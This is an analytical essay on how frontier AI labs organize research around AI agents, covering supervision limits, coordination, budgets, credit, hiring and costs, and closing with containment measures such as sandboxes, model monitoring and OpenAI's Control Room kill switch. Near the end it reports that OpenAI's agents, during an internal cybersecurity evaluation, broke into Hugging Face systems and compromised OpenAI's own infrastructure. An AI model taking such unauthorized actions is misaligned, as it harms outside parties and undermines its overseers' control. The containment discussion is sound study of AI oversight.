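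Every time she moves between sessions, she has to recall what that agent was trying, read what it has done since and decide whether to let it continue. Merging the results causes other problems. Two agents may have made changes to the document-loading code that pass their own tests but conflict with each other. The agent that tuned the baseline may have trained it for longer than the others trained their patterns, so the scores can't be compared. She could miss these faults even if she reads each agent's report carefully, because they only appear when she compares the reports.

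In remarks that Anthropic collected from its staff by May 2026, one employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another said that people have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. A third described days when everything breaks and they realize they no longer know what they have been working on. Anthropic chose these remarks from internal discussions, so they don't show how common such experiences are.

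### How many agents one person can direct

Suppose an agent works alone for *w* minutes before it needs the researcher, and each visit takes her *a* minutes, including the time to remember what the agent was doing. While she attends to one agent, the others keep working. The number she can keep busy is

*N* = 1 + *w*/*a*.

| Agent works alone for | Each visit takes | Agents she can keep busy |
|---|---|---|
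| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 6 |
| 50 minutes | 25 minutes | 3 |
| 4 hours | 10 minutes | 25 |
| 4 hours | 40 minutes | 7 |
| 4 hours | 60 minutes | 5 |

If agents can work alone for four hours instead of 50 minutes, she could direct 25 of them instead of 6, provided each visit takes no longer than before. But four hours of work usually takes longer to check. If each visit grows to 40 minutes, she can direct only 7 agents, and if it grows to an hour, only 5. Longer independent work lets her direct more agents only if the length of each visit grows by a smaller proportion than the time they work alone.

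The formula gives an upper limit, because agents finish at irregular times and some will wait while she is busy with another. Working at that limit would also leave her no time for reading, thinking or talking to colleagues. If she reserves half her day for those, the limit halves.

After OpenAI's September report, Fortune (2026) described a few people there as comfortable with many agents and most as using them more sparingly and hesitantly. By mid-October, most researchers were running at least four at once, but OpenAI counts each person's peak for the day and includes subagents. Someone counted as running sixteen agents may be working directly with only two, each of which manages seven subagents.

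Delegating supervision this way gets around the limit because the researcher visits two agents instead of sixteen, but she sees less of what the other fourteen did. If a lead agent misunderstands her instructions, it may pass the misunderstanding to all seven of its subagents, and their agreement could then make the result look more reliable than it is.

AI researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) interviewed John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines. Schulman said that a model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive, because work stalls wherever the model has worse judgement or cannot check itself well enough. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, described the opposite expectation,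 that once an agent is even slightly better than every human at AI research, a lab can run hundreds of thousands of copies, and their numbers will outweigh every other bottleneck.

### Many agents on one problem

Adding researchers may not by itself produce more discoveries. Phil Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery between them. A factory that doubles all its inputs, by contrast, can make at least twice as many goods by doing the same thing twice. Additional researchers help only if somebody can divide the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results.

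Trammell calls the means of using many researchers together "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project. In his model, a lab's effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or this technology. Standard economic models leave out the technology and assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

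Some experiments also have to wait for earlier ones. Suppose a project needs 60 hours of agent work, including a chain of five four-hour experiments in which each result determines what to try next. The project would take at least 20 hours whether the lab used three agents or thirty. A lab with spare compute could sometimes shorten the chain by running possible follow-up experiments before it knows which ones it will need. If each experiment has two possible results, and the result alone determines the next experiment, the lab could run all 31 possible experiments at once and finish the chain in four hours. This would be five times as fast but would use about six times as much compute, and most of the results would be irrelevant.

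Agents also waste effort when they choose the same approach. If 20 agents each pick at random from 20 promising approaches, they will cover about 13 on average. If each agent has a 50% chance of picking the same favourite and otherwise picks at random from the rest, they will cover only about 9. A simple list that assigns each agent a different approach would cover all 20.

Copies of the same model are closer to the second case. Trammell notes that their biases are highly correlated, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This fits Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, where agents did much better when each began with a different direction. Repetition is sometimes worthwhile because it helps catch false successes, but the lab should plan it deliberately.

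A lab can easily assign approaches it knows in advance, but in open-ended research, results keep changing which approaches look promising, so agents have to learn from one another and someone has to reassign them. Trammell thinks agents could be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of education or onboarding. Fine-tuning might eventually also make a group of agents think in more varied ways than a human team. He expects these advantages to produce a large but limited one-time gain.

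Trammell acknowledges that hardly anyone has studied how strong these limits are. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. A lab could run this test with its own tools to find when additional agents mostly duplicate work. It could repeat the test whenever it improved those tools, to learn whether money is better spent on more agents or on better coordination.

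### Choosing among more proposals than the lab can pursue

Anthropic says that its employees' work with highly capable models has led to an explosion of ideas, initiatives, tools and simulations, "far more than we have the capacity to pursue". The company gives no numbers and doesn't say how many of the ideas are good. But if the claim is right, managers there now find it harder to choose between projects than when each proposal took someone weeks to prepare.

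More proposals improve a lab's research only if the lab can still recognize the best ones. Suppose it can fund 20 projects. If the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution and the managers' ratings have a correlation of *r* with true quality, the average funded project is better than the average proposal by

*Q* = *ri* standard deviations,

where *i* depends on how selective the lab is. It is about 0.80 when the lab funds the top half of proposals and 2.06 when it funds the top 5%.

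| Proposals for 20 places | Correlation of ratings with quality | Average advantage of funded projects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.48 standard deviations |
| 400 | 0.6 | 1.24 standard deviations |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.41 standard deviations |

With equally accurate ratings, ten times as many proposals would more than double the advantage. But if the same few managers have a tenth of the time for each proposal and their ratings get much worse, the lab ends up with slightly weaker projects than before. Both comparisons assume the additional proposals are as good on average as the originals, which may be optimistic when an agent can write them in minutes.

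A lab could require a small pilot experiment with each proposal, which should make the ratings more accurate but uses compute. It could limit how many proposals each team submits, so that the people who know the work best do the first round of selection. It could also let researchers use small amounts of compute without approval and save senior staff's time for large runs. This avoids putting more resources into a decision than into the experiment, but if 500 researchers may each use 0.1% of a cluster at any time, together they can claim half of it.

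Managers also need rules for what agents may spend. In the Princeton-led study, agents either spent their model budget too fast or left much of it unused. A spending cap would prevent an agent from exceeding its budget but would not make it use the money well. Releasing the budget in stages, after a person has looked at the first results, would help with both problems but would interrupt that person more often.

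OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than agents at choosing promising directions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. One specialist in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, agreed but was not at all confident this would last long.

Once managers have decided, compute can move between projects within about a week. On 7 August, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning (which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour) fell by 59.2%. Those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Staff also told the company that they were finding other uses for the compute. The figures don't show whether the new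 uses were as valuable as the old ones.

### Who answers for an agent's work

Several people can miss an agent's mistake. For example, a researcher asks her agent to fix some training data, the agent gives the job to a subagent, an AI reviewer approves the change, and a manager includes the data in a large run. If the data turn out to be faulty, the researcher can say she relied on the reviewer, and the manager can say he relied on the researcher.

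The simplest rule is that whoever starts an agent is responsible for everything it and its subagents do. That researcher decides how much to check, so she should bear the consequences. But if she runs sixteen agents, she may not be able to explain everything they did, and the rule would make her responsible for work she has never seen. A lab could limit what people may delegate according to how much harm an error could do. Researchers could run as many agents as they liked on throwaway experiments, but a change to the data for a large run would need a named person who had read it and could explain it.

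It also matters who repairs the agents' mistakes. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct. If a researcher gets credit for a quick result and another team has to fix it, she has little reason to check more carefully next time.

### Evaluating staff

Agents make it harder to judge how much a person has contributed. Anthropic says it does not reward employees for how many lines of code they write, which is sensible when an agent can produce thousands in an hour. Counts of experiments or merged changes have the same weakness. OpenAI expects that research progress probably won't keep up with its figures for code and experiments.

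A manager could judge researchers by their decisions. Researchers could record what they expect from an experiment before it runs, and their manager could later compare the predictions with the results. This would work reasonably well for small experiments, which finish quickly and happen often, but badly for the decisions that matter most. A researcher may choose the direction of a large project only once or twice a year, and the outcome could easily depend on luck.

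Labs also have to decide who gets credit for an idea. OpenAI asked specialists where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from, and most credited people. The post-training and safety researchers credited humans with all the main ideas, although models had helped carry them out. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed solutions together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. People may overestimate their own share of joint work, and researchers have a further reason to do so if their careers depend on having ideas.

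### How juniors learn

At Anthropic, employees usually begin with tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken button. Later they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and have to work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. Agents now do much of the first two kinds of work, but people have learned to choose problems by doing that work themselves.

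One Anthropic employee said that Claude had finished a piece of work in a day or two with very little help, and that the results would have been mildly impressive from a junior colleague. A manager who can get such work from an agent has less reason to give it to a junior. If every manager makes the same choice, the lab may later have too few people who can choose problems well or recognize when an agent is wrong. The loss would be serious unless agents acquired that judgement within a couple of years, which would make the lab less dependent on senior researchers.

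Agents could also help juniors learn. Someone who sees the results of ten small experiments in the time one used to take gets more practice at guessing what will work. But she may not learn to spot a subtle bug if she has never spent a day looking for one. A lab could have juniors reproduce some results by hand, or give them the experiments with planted errors that it uses to test its AI checkers. Both would take time away from current research, so a manager under pressure to finish a model might skip them.

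New staff also learn by asking colleagues for help. An Anthropic employee said work had run on "a gift economy of small favors", in which asking someone to help with a script created a small debt and made the two people more aware of each other. Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee called each request to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration".

### Signs of reorganization at the labs

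The decline in requests for help at OpenAI, described earlier, is the clearest published sign that a lab has begun to reorganize around agents. The requests that stopped were probably mostly for the same small favours that the Anthropic employee missed. The team that stopped holding office hours is the best evidence, because it changed how its staff spent their time. Fortune reported that several teams had stopped, but OpenAI's own account mentions only one.

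This evidence is partly anecdotal. OpenAI gives no attendance figures for the office hours and relies partly on colleagues' impressions. It did measure the trend in the support channel, but that is only one of the main channels, and the chart counts only top-level posts. Researchers may also have moved some questions to private messages. Still, agents succeeded on 72% of technical questions in OpenAI's November figures, one of the highest rates for any kind of work, so it is plausible that agents replaced many of the requests.

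Receiving fewer questions could create new work for the support teams. If agents answer the easy questions, those that still reach a person will be harder on average. The teams would also lose a simple way to learn which tools confuse people. They could recover some of this information by having agents record the problems they solve and report the most common ones.

OpenAI says it has also hired people and transferred existing researchers to work on safety and alignment. It reports that documented staff time on this work rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth sped up after the company responded to the Hugging Face incident in July. Agents therefore changed hiring and roles at OpenAI, apparently more because of the dangers they posed than because of the labour they saved.

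All these figures come from the labs themselves. OpenAI's September report and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describe large changes in people's daily work, but no new reporting lines, team sizes or promotion rules. Anthropic may not have needed to reorganize to benefit from agents so far, since its researchers have mostly used models as assistants. But The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". If they do, Anthropic could need new rules for budgets and responsibility much more than it does now.

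### What made earlier computers pay

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002), Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied large American firms in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They found that computers contributed more to output at firms that also employed more skilled workers and gave teams and individuals more say over how they did their jobs. But firms chose their own practices, so better-run firms may simply have adopted both computers and decentralized work.

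Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen's *Americans Do IT Better* (2012) provides somewhat stronger evidence that management matters. American multinationals operating in Europe got more productivity from information technology than other multinationals did, and establishments they took over also began to get more from it. The paper attributes most of the advantage to stricter management of people, such as promoting and rewarding good performers and dealing promptly with poor ones.

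Frontier labs already have several of these practices. They hire highly skilled people, and the wide differences in agent use at OpenAI suggest that researchers have a lot of freedom in how they work. A lab therefore doesn't have to persuade its managers to let staff experiment, as a more hierarchical company might have to. But senior people still allocate most of the compute, so a researcher who is free to run sixteen agents may have to wait for permission to test what they produce.

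Labs may find it harder to keep rewarding good performance because agents inflate many of the measures a lab might use. The firms in Bloom and colleagues' study could often judge employees by familiar measures of output. A lab with excellent managers in 2024 could become worse at recognizing its best researchers if it kept judging them as it did then.

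## Lab size, talent density and the cost of reorganizing

New rules for budgets, credit and responsibility are easier to agree on when they affect fewer people. Frontier labs have a reputation as small, young companies full of exceptional people, although the leading ones, while still young, are no longer small. A lab that fit this description should be able to reorganize around agents more easily than a bank or a car maker could.

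### How big the labs are

Anthropic's figures are the most reliable because it has to answer for them to a regulator. It made its prospectus public on 26 October (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) and updated it on 17 November (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, citing the filing, reports that the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Headcount grew by about 170% in the year to 30 September 2026, which implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025.

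OpenAI has published nothing comparable. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* cites a *Financial Times* report from March that the company planned to grow from 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of 2026, or by about 12 people a day. The *Financial Times* relied on two unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the plan. Both companies were much smaller in 2023, when, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

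Figures for the other labs are rougher and about a year old. Google does not report DeepMind's headcount separately, but press estimates in 2025 put it at around 6,000. CNBC reported that Meta's AI group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, had just under 3,000 people after about 600 job cuts in October 2025. xAI's size is harder to estimate because it has employed many people to label training data. According to Business Insider, it laid off about 500 of them, roughly a third of that team, in September 2025.

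| Lab | Date | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 | 85 | Press report |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 | About 940 | Prospectus |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | About 1,960 | Calculated from the growth rate in the prospectus |
| Anthropic | September 2026 | 5,300 | Prospectus |
| OpenAI | February 2023 | 375 | Press report |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | 4,500 | Press report |
| OpenAI | End of 2026 | 8,000 | Reported plan |
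| Google DeepMind | 2025 | Around 6,000 | Press estimates |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | October 2025 | Just under 3,000 | Press report |

Labs rarely say how many of these people do research, and Ball's figure of 1,000 technical staff was only an illustration. Much of the growth is outside research. OpenAI planned to hire in sales and product development as well as research, and to recruit specialists who help businesses use its tools. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025), Anthropic was planning to expand its applied AI team fivefold that year to meet demand from abroad. The number of people who have to change how they do research is therefore probably much smaller than total headcount.

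### Why size makes change expensive

A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Frederick Brooks, who managed a huge software project at IBM, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to help explain why adding programmers to a late project tends to make it later. If every pair had to coordinate, Anthropic's growth from 940 people to 5,300 would have multiplied coordination work by about 32.

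No company has everyone dealing regularly with everyone else. Suppose people work in teams of ten, the leads of every ten neighbouring teams form a group, and the heads of those groups form another. Most people then deal regularly only with their own team.

| People | All possible pairs | Regular contacts with teams of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 45 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 4,995 |

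With clear boundaries between teams, contacts grow roughly in proportion to headcount, so the formula overstates the number of contacts by a factor of 100 for a company of 1,000. But the boundaries save time only while they stay fixed. A team that trains models doesn't need to know everyone on the data team if the two have agreed on the data's format. If agents start to prepare the data, the teams must agree again on who checks it, who pays for the compute and who fixes mistakes. Two teams of ten normally need 91 contacts, 45 within each team and one between the leads. While they work out a new arrangement, they may need many of the 190 possible contacts.

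Persuading people also takes longer in a larger organization. In Hyperdimensional, Ball describes a researcher who spends months refining a new idea, recruiting colleagues and convincing management to give it compute. Agents can speed up the refining, but they help much less with recruiting colleagues and convincing management.

Managers at the labs evidently believe that size slows them down. When Meta cut its AI group, its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told staff that "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". His statement does not prove that the cuts helped, and companies also have other reasons to describe layoffs that way.

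Large labs can still change direction quickly when their leaders insist. In December 2025, when OpenAI probably had several thousand staff, Sam Altman reportedly declared a "code red" there in response to Google's Gemini 3, paused non-core projects and moved teams to more urgent work. However, moving a team to another project leaves its habits mostly intact, and is simpler to order than a change in how every team reviews its work.

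### Inertia, age and knowledge in the structure

In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that customers, investors and regulators favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Organizations become reliable by doing things the same way each time, which also makes them hard to change. Hannan and Freeman expected this inertia to increase with age and size. They also thought that changing an organization's core was dangerous, because the organization loses the routines that kept it going and is for a while about as fragile as a new one. Small organizations attempt such changes more readily but are also more likely to die in the attempt.

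"Structural Inertia and Organizational Change" (Hannan and Freeman, 1984) defines inertia relative to how fast an organization's surroundings change, so even a lab that reorganizes within months would count as inert if new models arrived faster than it could adapt.

The demands for reliability have grown. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives Anthropic's revenue as $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay that much expect the service to work, and public shareholders will expect audited accounts and documented controls. By Hannan and Freeman's reasoning, this should make Anthropic harder to reorganize, even if it stopped hiring. Its seven founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, which lets them go ahead with a costly reorganization that other investors dislike but doesn't help them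 with a team that refuses to give up its own tools.

Being young does little to protect an organization from another kind of inertia. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), studied makers of the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Established firms repeatedly lost their lead when a new generation of machines used familiar components but fitted them together differently. Their engineers understood each component well but misunderstood how the components affected one another. The firms' knowledge of these interactions was built into the organization, in who talked to whom, which information people ignored and which solutions they tried first.

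One of these firms, Kasper Instruments, was small and only a few years old when it ran into trouble. Its engineers examined a competing machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own because they missed the differences that made it better.

Labs divide their work too, typically between groups that prepare data, pre-train models, post-train them and evaluate them. Agents may leave these jobs recognizable but change how they should connect. For example, if an agent can change the training data and evaluate the result in the same afternoon, it makes less sense for separate groups to do the two jobs and meet once a week. Staff who have only worked under the old division may see the agent only as a faster way to do their own job.

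In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. They estimated that adopting AI in production reduced productivity and profits at first, though early adopters that survived grew faster later. The short-run losses fell mainly on older businesses. About a third of the losses at older plants came from giving up structured management practices that had apparently been working.

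Using a survey of 850,000 firms, McElheran and colleagues found in *AI Adoption in America* (2024) that fewer than 6% of firms used AI in the late 2010s, but most very large ones did. Large firms were thus more likely to start using AI, while old firms found it harder to continue. A frontier lab is young and now fairly large, which on this evidence is a good combination for adoption. But factories were adopting systems such as machine vision alongside physical equipment, and an old plant's difficulties may come as much from its machines as from its habits. OpenAI, founded in 2015, has had much less time to accumulate old machines or habits.

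### What it costs to divert skilled people

Talent density, the share of staff who are highly skilled at an organization's core work, should make adoption easier because good engineers can judge a tool and repair it. The seven people who built Anthropic's new source control system in five months are a strong example. Skilled staff are also easier to move between jobs. Ball notes that OpenAI calls both researchers and engineers "Member of the Technical Staff" because lab executives regard the distinction as false. When agents take over part of the engineering, a lab like this has fewer job descriptions to renegotiate.

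The same people are very expensive. *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the British company spent £258 million on an average of 110 people, mostly in salaries and share awards. The accounting cost of share awards rises with a company's valuation, so part of this figure reflects investors' enthusiasm.

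At $100,000 per person per month, the earlier example of 20 people rebuilding tools for a year would cost $24 million. That is little compared with what Anthropic spends on chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. Spread over 5,300 people, more than it employed at the time, that is at least $230,000 per person per month. Much of the capacity serves customers, but the comparison suggests that a lab should worry less about the wages of the people rebuilding its tools than about how well it uses its chips in the meantime. If the rebuild takes away the researchers who know which experiments are worth running, the lab will use its chips on worse experiments.

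The cost also depends on who does the work, which the average doesn't show. Ball reports that labs routinely offer top people packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. At $100 million over four years, three months of one such person's time would cost over $6 million, a quarter of the cost of the whole 20-person rebuild.

A lab may still need those people, because much of what agents need to know may be in these people's heads. This kind of dependence is common in software. In *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, Guilherme Avelino and colleagues (2016) examined 133 popular GitHub projects and estimated how many developers would have to leave before each project was in serious trouble. For about two-thirds, the estimate was one or two. Labs pay their engineers and can assign more than one to a system, so their dependence is probably less extreme.

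Research groups seem to cope better with the loss of a leading member than that would suggest. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues followed the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died during their careers. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by only 5 to 8%, though it didn't recover. A researcher who spends three months documenting a training system probably disrupts her group less, since she is still there to answer questions. A lab could take up less of her time by having an agent interview her for an hour a week and write the documents, so that she only has to correct them.

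### Whether experts gain the most from agents

Some of the best-known studies suggest that experts gain less from AI than other people do. If so, a lab full of experts would benefit less from agents. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who received an AI assistant. The workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled workers improved most, while the most experienced got only slightly faster and their quality fell a little. The assistant was trained on the best workers' conversations, so those workers had little to learn from it.

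Results were even less encouraging in METR's 2025 trial, where 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks in projects they knew well when they could use AI. But they used tools from early 2025, which could do far less alone than current agents, so the trial is better evidence of the value of knowing a codebase than of what experts gain from AI today.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024), a study of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, found the opposite pattern. Some received an AI business adviser. Among them, those who had been doing well improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly got about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Here the user had to decide what to ask and which advice to follow.

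Directing a research agent is closer to the Kenyan case. The agent supplies labour, and the researcher has to choose the task and recognize a bad answer. Toner and colleagues report that a highly successful machine-learning researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Choosing those tasks well is part of his skill, whereas in support work customers choose the problems.

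Experts may still see a smaller percentage gain because agents can do less of their work. Suppose agents make coding ten times as fast. A junior engineer who spends 80% of her time on coding becomes about 3.6 times as productive, and a senior researcher who spends 30% on it only about 1.4 times. The lab might value the senior researcher's gain more if he uses the extra hours to decide what everyone else works on.

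Gains at Anthropic may be very uneven, judging by the company's figures. Mint reports that in the third quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company's figure for the typical engineer in the previous quarter was eight times. Better models probably explain part of the jump. But if "typical" means the median and "average" means the mean, a minority of extremely heavy users could account for much of the rest. Anthropic could check whether these users are also its best researchers by comparing its staff's gains with their managers' ratings of them from before agents arrived.

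### Stand-alone labs and labs inside large companies

A lab inside a large company starts with more infrastructure. Google DeepMind can use a shared codebase, testing systems and chips that Google spent decades and many billions of dollars developing. It can also rely on Google's advertising profits when an expensive project takes longer than planned.

However, the teams that own these systems also serve other customers. A research team that wants an agent to launch jobs on a shared cluster may need approval from the people responsible for the cluster, security, privacy and the products that use the same machines. Suppose each owner has a 90% chance of approving a request within a week, independently of the others. A request that needs three approvals has a 73% chance of getting them all within the week, and one that needs ten has a 35% chance. Holding the meetings at the same time doesn't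 solve this, because the request still has to wait for the slowest owner.

A stand-alone lab has fewer competing priorities. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having its models improve themselves, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do so. A manager there can cite that plan when asking for engineers to work on tools for agents. A manager at Google or Meta has to compete with search, advertising or social media for some of the same engineers.

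The two kinds of lab no longer differ as clearly in capital as they did. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can easily afford a year's work on its tools.

An independent lab's infrastructure can be complicated too. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, and up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips that it rents through two smaller providers. Its engineers therefore have to make training and serving work on several kinds of chip in data centres that other companies run. An agent that can diagnose a failure on one system may need different commands, permissions and documents on another. When a fault lies with a provider, the lab also has to wait for the provider to fix it. Google has more systems in total, but it can standardize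 them or change them to suit DeepMind.

A lab's independence probably matters less than how many owners must approve a change. A large company can give its lab a separate cluster and codebase, as a stand-alone lab would have, but the lab then loses some of the shared infrastructure that made it useful to be part of the company. As a compromise, the company could copy only what agents need for research and keep the usual approvals for systems that serve customers.

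### What rapid hiring does to the advantage

Anthropic's headcount rose from about 1,960 to 5,300 in the year to September 2026, so at least 63% of its employees had joined within that year. The true share is higher, since some of the original staff must have left. In one respect this makes the company even easier to change, because most of its employees never worked there without capable agents and have no old routine to give up.

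But new staff need help from experienced colleagues. Suppose the new arrivals came at a steady rate and each took up a tenth of a colleague's time for the first six months. At any moment, about 1,670 people would be in their first six months, and helping them would take the equivalent of 167 full-time staff, or 8.5% of the 1,960 who were there at the start. This work would fall mostly on the most knowledgeable staff, whom a lab also needs to rebuild its tools.

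Agents can take over some of this teaching. Toner and colleagues quote an Anthropic account of new data scientists who gave Claude Code their whole codebase so that it could explain which files mattered and where the data on a dashboard came from. Agents can explain only what somebody has written down. In a company of 85 people, a newcomer could learn the rest by talking to colleagues, so there was little reason to record it. A lab that adds 12 people every day has to write down its conventions whether or not it uses agents, and the documents then help both new hires and agents.

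Hiring also adds management layers and offices. In September 2025, Anthropic was recruiting for more than 100 posts in Dublin, London and Zurich and planning an office in Tokyo. A question between San Francisco and Tokyo can easily wait overnight, and so can a decision about what an agent should do next. Once new managers have their own teams and budgets, a lab has to persuade them before it can redraw the boundaries between teams. A lab that expects agents to change its structure therefore has a reason to reorganize before it hires the next thousand people.

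## Security limits, monitoring and safety pauses

Some of the approvals that slow agents down exist to protect the lab from the agents. A research agent is most useful when it can edit the lab's code, launch jobs on the cluster and load model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). With that access, an agent that misunderstands its task could delete a colleague's data, waste time on thousands of chips or expose the weights to theft.

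Banks and hospitals restrict their software too, but the vendor has usually tested the agents they buy and added safeguards. A lab's staff use models that the lab is still testing. Early access to these models is one of a lab's main advantages over its customers, but it requires the lab to contain them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that some cybersecurity tests deliberately run models with reduced safeguards to measure their capabilities accurately. These tests also reward persistence, and labs run them many thousands of times. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something dangerous in each run, there is a 63% chance that it will do so at least once in 10,000 runs.

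### What containment adds to the work

In the earlier example of a training run that slowed down overnight, the quickest way to let an agent investigate is to give it the researcher's account. A more careful lab would run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, and let it read only that run's logs. The lab would record everything the agent did and have another model watch for actions outside the task. The agent would need permission to restart the job, and a person would get an alert if something looked wrong.

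Narrow permissions work against the effort to make a lab's systems legible to agents. Somebody has to foresee what access each task will need, and an agent with too little will get stuck. Network limits cause similar problems. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so an agent there can't look up a new paper or download a software package unless the lab keeps an internal copy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both removed some shared internal services because a weakness in one could affect many projects. Teams may then have to maintain separate versions of tools they used to share.

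OpenAI has also centralized the power to stop research jobs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes the company's Control Room, where every research job must be registered. Jobs that involve agents also need an approved safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the work is safe enough to run. When someone orders a job to stop, it loses access to model output within 35 seconds. A one-day wait for approval would add little to a month-long training run but would double the time needed for a one-day experiment. A lab could reduce this delay by approving a class of small experiments at once.

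A central control can also fail. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that if Control Room goes down, frontier research loses access to models until the system recovers. Even with 99.9% uptime, researchers would lose access for almost nine hours a year.

Agents that work alongside staff need wider access than agents in training. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) reports that agents in internal use at OpenAI can reach more of the internet, Slack, the codebase and internal infrastructure, which the company considers riskier. OpenAI therefore relies more on the model's good behaviour and on real-time monitoring than it does in training, where it can cut the connection.

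### OpenAI's shutdown in July

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are self-contained environments for running programs. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks needs somewhere to run the model's code because the result determines the reward.

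OpenAI restored the service with significant new restrictions, but the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then examined each kind of job separately. Some jobs could resume under the new controls, while others needed further changes. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

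OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts who put the compute cost of investigating the incident at $4 million to $15 million. This estimate excludes engineers' time and the experiments researchers could not run, which may have cost much more.

### Where the compute went in August

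On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities and required work with it to move to more secure environments. The shifts in compute described earlier, a 59.2% fall for Astra-class models and a 17.2% rise for other models that offset about 85% of it, show how large the Astra work was. If *a* is its share of the total before the new limits, then

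0.172(1 − *a*) = 0.85 × 0.592*a*,

which gives *a* ≈ 0.255, or about a quarter.

| Chips, per 100 allocated before the new limits | Before | Following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total therefore fell by only about 2%, but the chips may have been doing less valuable work. For every 100 chips, Astra-class research lost about 15 and other research gained about 13. If a chip was half as useful on the other models as on Astra, OpenAI lost the equivalent of almost 9 Astra chips per 100, rather than 2. Researchers had probably considered some of the added experiments less urgent the week before.

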